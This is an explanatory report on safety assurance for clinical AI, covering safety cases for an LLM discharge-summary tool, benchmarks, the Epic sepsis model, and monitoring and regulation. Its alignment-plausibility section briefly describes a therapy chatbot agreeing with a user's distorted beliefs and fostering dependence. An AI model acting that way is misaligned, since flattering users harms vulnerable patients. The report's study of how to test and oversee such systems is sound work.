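A hazard log lists risks and controls but not the reasons the controls should be enough. Many safety cases give those reasons in a structure called claims-arguments-evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence as facts people can trust, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. Writers usually break a large claim into ones small enough to test.

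The top claim for the discharge tool might be: "On this hospital's medical wards, patients whose doctors use version 3 of the tool are no more likely to be harmed by a missing drug allergy than patients whose doctors write the summary themselves." This claim specifies the place, version, harm and comparator. PRSB similarly expects software to do at least as well as people copying out the information by hand.

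| Smaller claim | Why it supports the top claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every allergy in the allergy field reaches the GP's system in a usable form | The model plays no part in this step | Inspection of the code and tests on thousands of records | Strong |
| The model rarely omits an allergy that appears only in the notes | Few omissions are left for doctors to catch | Repeated tests on old records in which clinicians have marked every allergy | Moderate |
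| Doctors catch most of the omissions that remain | The GP receives the corrected summary | A trial in which researchers remove allergies from drafts and count how many doctors put back | Weak or missing |

To support the words "no more likely", the maker would also need to know how often doctors forget an allergy when they write summaries themselves.

Published studies provide some evidence on the second claim but do not settle it. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 notes that a language model had written from mock GP consultations. The model left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and about one omission in six could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The researchers work for a company that makes an AI scribe. They do not give a separate rate for allergies,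 and a hospital stay produces far more text than a GP consultation, so the maker of the discharge tool would need to run its own tests.

The safety case is weakest where it relies on doctors to catch errors. An audit of 50 AI drafts in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one invented detail, a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted this detail. The one who left it in was the least experienced, and junior doctors write many discharge summaries.

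An omission from an AI summary is probably harder to catch than an invention. If the summary mentions a splint, the doctor may remember that the patient didn't have one, but nothing in the summary shows that an allergy has been left out. The doctor has to look for it in the notes, which is the work the tool was supposed to save, and automation bias may make doctors less likely to look. Omissions also seem to be common. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors gave feedback on 147 AI summaries and reported missing or confusing information more often than inventions.

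The maker could strengthen the argument by relying less on doctors' vigilance. For instance, the software could search the notes for drug names near words such as "rash" or "reaction" and show those passages beside the draft. It could also require the doctor to confirm the patient's allergies before the draft appears. Under ISO 14971, design changes like these take priority over a reminder to read carefully.

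### Why AI strains the method

Traditional safety cases assume that a system does the same thing whenever it receives the same input. A language model working from a patient's record may include an allergy in one draft and omit it from the next, although the record has not changed. If it omits the allergy once in 50 drafts on average, a single test of that record will miss the problem 98% of the time, and a set of 50 tests will still miss it about 36% of the time.

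There is also no single correct summary to compare a draft with, so researchers often ask clinicians for ratings. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were written by AI. The AI versions were less complete but more concise, and the total scores did not differ. Equal totals would be poor evidence for the allergy claim, because leaving out an allergy also makes a summary more concise. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review, points out that averages hide rare but serious errors. It describes a study in which 5.3% of 356 notes by AI scribes contained an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected.

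A safety case also applies to only one version of a system, and small changes can have large effects. Asgari and colleagues tested different instructions for a model writing notes on the same 25 consultations. One set, which included an instruction always to record whether the patient had drug allergies, cut serious omissions from 24 to 10. Having the model list the facts before it wrote the note increased them from 24 to 47.

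The maker of the discharge tool would know that it had changed the instructions, but it may not know when the foundation model changes. Lee and colleagues regard this as one of the main reasons older safety cases do not fit AI. An update also makes the hazard more severe, because a new version could omit allergies from every summary in every hospital that used it, and several patients could die before anyone noticed. That consequence would be catastrophic, so the best possible score would be 3. The update needs its own entry in the hazard log, with its own controls, such as a test that the maker runs before any hospital receives the new version.

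Finally, the controls affect one another. The doctors in the example catch 90% of the eight omissions a year that get past the software, which leaves 0.8. Suppose a better model reduces the eight to four, but doctors then see so few mistakes that they check less carefully and catch only 70%. That leaves 1.2 omissions a year, so the summaries are less safe than before. A safety case that multiplies the two rates as if they were independent would not account for this.

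NHS England accepts that the 2018 standards do not deal adequately with AI, and its consultation on revising them closes on September 11, 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. In *Safety principles for medical summarization using generative AI*, Obika, Kelly and colleagues (2024) had already proposed keeping existing safety standards for AI summaries and adding new methods for language models. Three later proposals do this in different ways.

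### Explanations as evidence

Robert Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, wants safety officers to examine why a model gives its answers as well as how often they are right. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, calls the proposal the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework. It adds explanations to the existing NHS documents at five points:

- When looking for hazards, the maker examines which inputs influence the model most.
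- During testing, it checks whether individual predictions follow sensible clinical reasoning.
- Clinicians then try out the explanations to see whether they are clear and useful.
- The safety case records how each control changed the model's behaviour.
- After release, the maker watches for changes in the model's reasoning.

Gigiu's example is a simulated system that predicts sepsis. An analysis showed that it relied too much on age and white blood cell count and too little on breathing rate and lactate, a chemical in the blood that rises in severe illness. It might therefore miss unusual cases. The developer entered this in the hazard log, retrained the model and checked again how much it relied on each measure. No hospital used the system, so the example shows where the evidence would go in a safety case but not whether it would protect anyone.

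The framework suits a sepsis predictor better than a tool that writes discharge summaries. Some methods link each statement in a summary to its source in the patient's record, but they can't detect an omitted allergy because there is no statement to link. A developer could also list the parts of the record that the summary didn't use, though most of those omissions would be harmless. Gigiu accepts that explanations can mislead and treats them as "corroborative rather than conclusive", for use alongside ordinary tests.

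### Safety cases that update with live data

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, offer reusable templates for safety cases. The templates cover common problems with AI, such as the lack of a correct answer to compare the system's output with, frequent updates, and the need to decide in advance how much risk is too much. They also tie claims to live measurements, so that a claim loses its support when those measurements worsen.

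For the discharge tool, the hospital could compare every signed summary with the record's allergy field and set a limit of, say, one mismatch in 10,000. Above that limit, the safety case would no longer support the top claim, and doctors would go back to writing summaries themselves. The check would quickly catch an update that broke the copying, but it would miss errors involving an allergy recorded only in the notes, because the allergy field would have no entry to compare with the summary. Clinicians would still have to read a sample of full records to find those errors, so live data are hardest to get for the part of the argument that most needs them.

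The researchers applied their templates to a real use, a system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. Mistakes are more dangerous in a hospital, where a missed allergy can kill someone within minutes, and nobody has yet shown that the templates work there.

### Alignment plausibility

Regulators are more willing to believe a trial of a new drug if scientists can explain how the drug works in the body, which is called biological plausibility. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, propose an equivalent for AI. A maker would have to justify three things:

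- the values it wants the system to follow, written down in enough detail for clinicians and patients to dispute them
- the training that is supposed to instil those values
- the oversight that would detect harm once people use the system.

A general instruction to be helpful does not tell a mental health chatbot to question a user's distorted belief gently instead of agreeing with it. Oversight would have to follow users over weeks to catch slow harms such as dependence on the chatbot.

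A safety case can rest on the argument that a system is incapable of harm, that outside controls prevent harm, or that the system can be trusted despite being capable of harm. Williams and colleagues think only the argument from trust works for a therapy chatbot, since it can obviously say harmful things and a filter that checks single messages will miss harm that builds up gradually. They suggest their approach could help companies meet Australia's requirements for chatbots with a medical purpose.

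The discharge tool shows why this would be a poor standard for all medical AI. Its maker can prevent most of the harm by copying one field, and checking that the field was copied is far easier than verifying a model's values. Trust matters more when software holds long private conversations than when it drafts letters.

Williams and colleagues illustrate the idea only with TheraGPT, a fictional therapy product. They admit that the science needed to check such arguments is much less mature than the biology behind drugs, and call their standard "deliberately aspirational". Even in medicine, a good explanation can be wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. The drugs seemed certain to save lives until a large trial found that two of them increased deaths. Williams and colleagues ask for evidence from before and after release, but they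 would mostly let developers choose the measures, so a developer could pick the ones that make its product look good.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The engineer Nancy Leveson has criticized safety cases in general. She argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may not notice evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is dangerous.

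The best-known example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, even though the Nimrod had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that those responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. A careful safety case would have found the danger. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and rename them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption of safety.

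Defenders of safety cases reply that critics can at least challenge a written argument. In the discharge example, anyone who reads the table of claims can see that the evidence about doctors is missing, but someone has to read it looking for gaps. The hospital is a second reader under DCB0160, though it may be keen to get the tool. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or an accredited outside organisation also check safety cases.

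AI might also help criticize safety cases. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, some of which used the models to find "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a safety claim. The models produced ideas quickly but tended to miss rare hazards, so they are better used to supplement a critic than to replace one. The researchers propose a system for medical devices in which software suggests and challenges hazards and an expert decides, but they have not yet tested it.

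The complaint about paperwork is partly about cost. Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 91% of respondents named certification costs as a reason for withdrawing medical devices from the EU market. Certification involves much more than a safety case, but small companies struggle to pay for the experts needed for either.

Delaying a tool also means losing its benefits, even if it only drafts letters. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a rehabilitation service where AI cut the typical time to complete a discharge summary from 23 minutes to 10. If the hospital in the example saved as much on each of its 40,000 summaries, it would lose about 720 hours of doctors' time for every month spent on the safety case. However, when the service checked 11 of its summaries for safety, nine contained an error that a therapist had to deal with. A hospital that skipped the safety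 work would save those hours without knowing which errors it was sending to GPs.

The people who use the NHS standards mostly want to improve them. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025 with manufacturers, health care providers and clinical safety officers, and all of them wanted to keep the requirements mandatory. Some participants earn their living from this work, but the manufacturers bear much of its cost. The groups asked for less duplication and for stricter requirements where the risk is higher, so that a tool that books appointments would need a much shorter safety case than one that drafts discharge summaries. They also thought enforcement was too weak. At present a hospital can start using a system with a poor safety case, or none, and face few consequences.

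## Testing, independent assessment and monitoring

Checking a safety case requires test results. Testing a language model usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers.

### How benchmarks score a language model

Early medical benchmarks used multiple-choice exam questions. Newer ones let the model answer in its own words and score the answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should include or avoid.

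OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, with rubrics written by 262 doctors for grading a model's answers. Each rubric item is worth between −10 and 10 points. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks which items an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain, and the rubric for grading the AI's answer gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for explaining the possible causes clearly. An answer that only tells them to call an ambulance scores 10 out of 20, the same as one that does everything else but never mentions an ambulance, even though the user could die if they don't call one.

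OpenAI's best model at the time, o3, scored 60%, while GPT-4o, the model in the Kenyan trial, scored 32%. GPT-5 scored 67% three months later, but only 46% on the 1,000 hardest conversations. When OpenAI had o3 answer each question 16 times and counted only the worst answer, its score fell by about a third, which matters because a patient who asks once cannot tell whether they got a bad answer.

MedHELM, from Stanford University, covers a wider range of work. Its developers worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 medical tasks, then matched the tasks to 35 sets of test questions. Some questions have a single correct answer, and a jury of language models marks the answers to the rest. In the first results, published in 2025, the nine models tested did better at writing clinical notes (0.73 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1) than at supporting clinical decisions (0.56 to 0.72). MedHELM ranks models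 by how often they beat one another, so a model can come first without being good enough to use on patients. DeepSeek R1 ranked highest, winning 66% of its comparisons.

In *GAPS* (2025), Chen, Sun and colleagues propose a stricter scoring method that fails any answer containing a catastrophic error, however good the rest of it is. The method also varies how much reasoning a question requires, checks whether the answer is complete, and adds irrelevant or false information to test how well the model handles it. Software wrote the 92 test questions, all on lung cancer, from clinical guidelines.

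GPT-5 scored 0.72 on questions of fact and 0.68 on decisions that the guidelines cover, but only 0.45 on the hardest questions, where the evidence was thin or conflicting. The other four models scored below 0.35 on the hardest questions. Claude Opus 4 made 25% of the catastrophic errors listed in the rubrics for these questions, compared with 3.3% for questions of fact. There were only seven of the hardest questions, with about 16 catastrophic errors listed, so the 25% represents about four errors.

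False information lowered scores more than irrelevant detail did. On decisions that the guidelines cover, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.62 with a clean question, 0.60 with irrelevant details added and 0.33 with a false statement added. Patients often get facts about their own illness wrong, so this weakness could matter in practice. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

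A high test score does not show how well a model would help ordinary people, as the experiment by Bean and colleagues made clear. Models may also have been trained on public test questions. On HealthBench, an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, marks OpenAI's other models and might favour their style. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, which is reassuring but does not rule out such a bias.

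### The Epic sepsis model

Software that predicts illness from hospital records can work well on patients like those its makers studied but badly on others. External validation means testing the software on patients from other places or periods.

Hundreds of American hospitals had Epic's sepsis model before outside researchers published a large test of it. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan looked back at 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They counted an alarm if the model's score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended, before the patient developed sepsis.

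| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and raised no alarm for 83% of the others (its specificity). Only 12% of its alarms were correct. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all those with sepsis.

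The researchers also calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

A hospital that had relied on Epic's figures would have expected far better results, though Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before using it. Reporters at STAT, a health news site, found that the model used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its warnings came after a doctor already suspected an infection. In 2022 Epic revised the model to rely less on those orders and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

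One external validation does not establish how well a model will perform elsewhere. When Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the original version of Epic's sepsis prediction model at nine hospitals in one network, the area under the curve ranged from 0.55 to 0.73.

### Why rarer diseases bring more false alarms

As the cancer screening example showed, most alarms can be false when a disease is rare. For a fixed sensitivity and specificity, a formula gives the exact share:

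share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. The table applies the Michigan figures of 33% and 83% to 10,000 patients.

| Patients with sepsis | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | False alarms for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
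| 20% | 660 | 1,360 | 33% | 2 |
| 6.6% (Michigan) | 218 | 1,588 | 12% | 7 |
| 2% | 66 | 1,666 | 4% | 25 |
| 1% | 33 | 1,683 | 2% | 51 |

A company could test this model in an intensive care unit where 20% of patients have sepsis and truthfully report that a third of its alarms are correct. On an ordinary ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, the model would produce about 25 false alarms for each correct one, and nurses would probably start ignoring its alarms.

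The same calculation is simpler with odds, meaning the number of patients with sepsis for each patient without it. An alarm multiplies the odds by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which here is 0.33 ÷ 0.17, or about 1.9. So an alarm from this model roughly doubles the odds of sepsis at any hospital, which doesn't help much if the odds were low to begin with.

### Reporting standards

Readers can judge a study only if it reports where its patients came from and how the software worked. Groups of researchers and journal editors have agreed on checklists of what different kinds of study should report.

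| Standard | Kind of study | What researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or testing a model that predicts illness | The source of the data, who was included, how many patients there were, how the researchers handled missing data, and accuracy overall and in different groups |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use with real patients | How clinicians used the advice, errors and malfunctions, and any changes to the software during the study |
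| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | The exact version, how staff chose and entered the data, the skills users needed, and an analysis of errors |

The standards would make it easier to spot a model trained only on data from one hospital's patients. But they do not set a minimum accuracy, so a study can meet every item on the checklist even if the product it describes is useless. They also apply only to published research, and a company can sell software without publishing any.

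### The dispute over assurance laboratories

In December 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, published a proposal in the medical journal JAMA for a national network of "assurance laboratories". The laboratories would test AI products on data from varied groups of patients and publish the results, so that hospitals would not each have to repeat the work. Officials from the FDA and the federal health IT office helped write the proposal.

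The most likely hosts for the testing laboratories were large academic hospitals, some of which develop AI themselves, and the coalition's members included Microsoft and Google. Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that big companies and hospitals would be judging their smaller competitors. Participation was meant to be voluntary, but if hospitals bought only products that had passed, a start-up would need its rivals' approval to reach the market. The coalition's defenders could reply that few other organisations have enough patient records to run the tests. Both points are fair, and a laboratory with no products of its own could meet the objection if hospitals gave it access to their records.

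The Trump administration sided with the critics in 2025 and made clear that the coalition did not speak for the government. The laboratories have not become an official route to market. The coalition still works on evaluation, and in July 2026 it launched a programme to help public health agencies test and adopt generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026).

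### Certificates for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends that hospitals put someone in charge of AI, protect patients' data, tell patients when AI affects their care, check tools for risk and bias, monitor them, train staff and report safety incidents confidentially.

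In 2026 the Joint Commission added a certificate for responsible health AI, which its leaders say should suit small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). The first organisation to earn it was Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey system that had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*), so its success is little evidence of whether a rural clinic could do the same. Another accreditor, URAC, announced its first AI accreditations the same month, to three companies (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*).

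The Joint Commission's certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular product works. A well-run hospital with every recommended committee could still have bought the original Epic model, though it would probably have found the problem sooner.

### The end of the federal model label

For a short time, a federal rule required makers of electronic health records to give American hospitals a standard set of facts about predictive software. The 2023 rule, HTI-1, covered makers that wanted federal certification. From January 2025, they had to manage the risks of any predictive tool in their software and show users 31 facts about it, such as who had paid for it, what data it had learned from, how well it worked and how they would monitor it. The rule applied to tools that learn from examples, whatever the level of risk, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*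 (2024). The California Attorney General (2026) compared this list of facts, called a "model card", to a nutrition label in a letter opposing its removal.

The federal health IT office, ONC, finalised the removal of both requirements on October 26, 2026, in a rule called HTI-5. It had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria. After public comments it dropped only 14, but it still removed the model card. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026.

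ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that the work they required discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings from the whole rule, not just the model card change, at about $108 million a year. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health records software companies, welcomed several of the rule's changes but did not single out the one to model cards.

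Most commenters on the model card wanted to keep it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some pointed out that the card was read mainly by the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, so it mattered little that clinicians ignored it. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools are also exempt from FDA review, which leaves only the discrimination rules. This is the strongest objection to ONC's reasoning, because ONC is relying on the FDA, which has chosen not to review much of this software.

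The model card had limits because the company filled it in, so Epic could have entered its own accuracy figures for the sepsis model. But a hospital could also have seen from the card whether anyone outside the company had tested the model. Hospitals can still ask for this information in their contracts, although a small hospital has less power to insist on it than a large chain.

### Assessment by outsiders

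Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow the distinction between audit and assurance from accounting. In their terms, an audit checks a system's results, usually after release, and looks for violations. Assurance also examines how people built and used the system, starts earlier and recommends improvements.

An outside assessor first works out who is responsible for each stage, from deciding that the system is needed to monitoring it. The assessor then interviews those people, along with users and others the system affects, rates the work at each stage against a table of good practice, and inspects the data and test results. The final report lists the problems and how to fix them.

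The researchers tried this method on a company's document-labelling tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the method. They found problems specific to each system. They have not tried the method in health care or shown that it improves systems. Interviews about a sepsis alert, however, could reveal problems that accuracy figures leave out, such as nurses silencing the alarm without reading it.

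An outside assessor has less reason than the maker to hide bad results, but may not get the data needed to find them. If the maker chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor also has a reason to be lenient.

### Detecting drift and missed cases

A tool that passed every test can become less accurate later, which the FDA calls performance drift. The causes include changes in clinical practice, as 24x7 reports, and changes in the patients. When Covid arrived in 2020, Epic's model issued 43% more sepsis alerts across 24 American hospitals, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients and nobody had changed the model. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off.

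Hospitals can spot some drift quickly by monitoring the data that goes into the software and how often it raises an alarm. A sudden change in either is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that accuracy has fallen, because more alarms might be correct during an epidemic, for example. To measure accuracy, staff have to find out which patients were really ill, which can take weeks or years.

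Missed cases are especially hard to find because nobody follows up a patient whom the software has cleared. In the earlier cancer screening example, the software cleared 9,415 people, of whom 10 had cancer. If doctors rechecked 500 of those people at random, they would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the missed cancers. Linking the software's results to later cancer diagnoses would find more of them, but only after patients had become ill.

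Small hospitals have too few patients to measure drift on their own. Suppose a program normally misses 10% of cases of a disease, and a hospital sees 20 cases a year. If the miss rate doubles to 20%, the hospital should expect four missed cases instead of two. But it has a 41% chance of seeing three or fewer, and even a program working normally will miss four or more in 13% of years. A network with 1,000 cases would see misses rise from about 100 to 200 and would almost certainly notice. This is a good reason to share data between institutions, as the American Medical Informatics Association recommended in its comments to the FDA (AMIA, *Washington Download*, 2025).

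Records of human review can also show how a system is performing. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. The share that clinicians approved is not quite an error rate, because a cautious system may pass doubtful cases to a person on purpose. But without these records nobody could ask how many patients would have been denied approval if the AI had decided alone.

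### Reviewing individual failures

Statistics can show that a tool is getting worse without showing why. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality meetings, where they review a death or complication to learn from it rather than assign blame. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose the same kind of meeting for AI, including for near misses in which nobody was hurt.

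After someone reports a problem, staff record what the AI was asked, what it answered, what it should have answered and what the clinician did. They save the logs and the version number if they can, because a later version may not repeat the mistake. A group that includes clinicians and IT specialists then classifies the failure in four steps and gives a named person a deadline for fixing it.

One of the proposal's examples concerns methotrexate, a drug that patients with arthritis usually take once a week and that can be fatal if taken every day.

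| Step | Methotrexate example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The medication history was incomplete, and a pill bottle from elsewhere suggested a daily dose |
| Mechanism | The AI trusted the bottle and did not recognise a well-known danger |
| Effect on care | It recommended a prescription that could have seriously harmed the patient |
| Corrective action | Add an ordinary software check on how often the patient takes the drug, and have a pharmacist review high-risk repeat prescriptions |

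Another doctor could have made the same mistake if the group had blamed only the one who accepted the advice. Blaming only the AI might have led the group to wait for a better model when a simple check would have prevented the harm.

Two clinicians independently classified five example cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because both had helped design it and the cases were illustrations. No hospital has yet shown that the meetings reduce harm. They would also miss failures that nobody notices, and the proposal excludes patients who use chatbots on their own.

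### Who should monitor, and who should pay

In late 2025, the FDA opened a consultation on how AI devices perform after sale, which drew more than 100 comments. According to Healthcare Dive, the main disagreement was over who should monitor that performance.

AdvaMed, the device makers' group, said existing quality rules provide strong safeguards and that extra rules could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. Epic's experience during Covid gives good reason to doubt this, because a model that stays the same can still fail when the patients change.

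Hospitals and surgeons wanted manufacturers to monitor medical AI. The American Hospital Association (AHA) argued that hospitals often cannot see how an AI system reaches its answers, which makes faults hard to find. It asked the FDA to require anything from periodic retesting to continuous monitoring, depending on the risk, and to add AI-specific problems to its incident reports. But it wanted the FDA to leave out administrative tools and exempt decision support, according to 24x7. ONC's new rule removes manufacturers' duties for many of those tools, so any monitoring will be up to hospitals.

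Patients asked for more openness and for measures that reflect their own experience. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that when a device goes wrong, patients may face extra appointments, unnecessary tests and distress, harms that the usual measures rarely include. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted companies to disclose when they update a model.

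Monitoring medical AI takes both the manufacturer and the hospital. The manufacturer knows when the software has changed and can compare hundreds of hospitals, but only the hospital knows what happened to the patient and whether staff followed the software's advice. It would be sensible for the hospital to supply outcomes and the manufacturer to analyse them, with an outsider able to check the results. The manufacturer would probably raise its price to cover this work, but it could spread the cost over all its customers.

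If each hospital has to do its own monitoring, small ones pay far more per patient. For example, if monitoring one tool costs $50,000 a year in staff time, that is $2 per admission at a hospital with 25,000 admissions a year and $50 at one with 1,000. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that some rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI at all. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) found that only 61% of the American hospitals that used predictive models in 2023 had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, and that hospitals with more money were more likely to have done so.

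In June 2026 the US health department reported that the health sector wanted its help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). Four months later the department finalised the rule that removes the model card. The FDA raised monitoring again in its August discussion paper but has not proposed requiring it. A rural hospital that cannot afford to check a sepsis alert can therefore either go without it, and perhaps lose patients it would have saved, or use it without knowing whether it works there.
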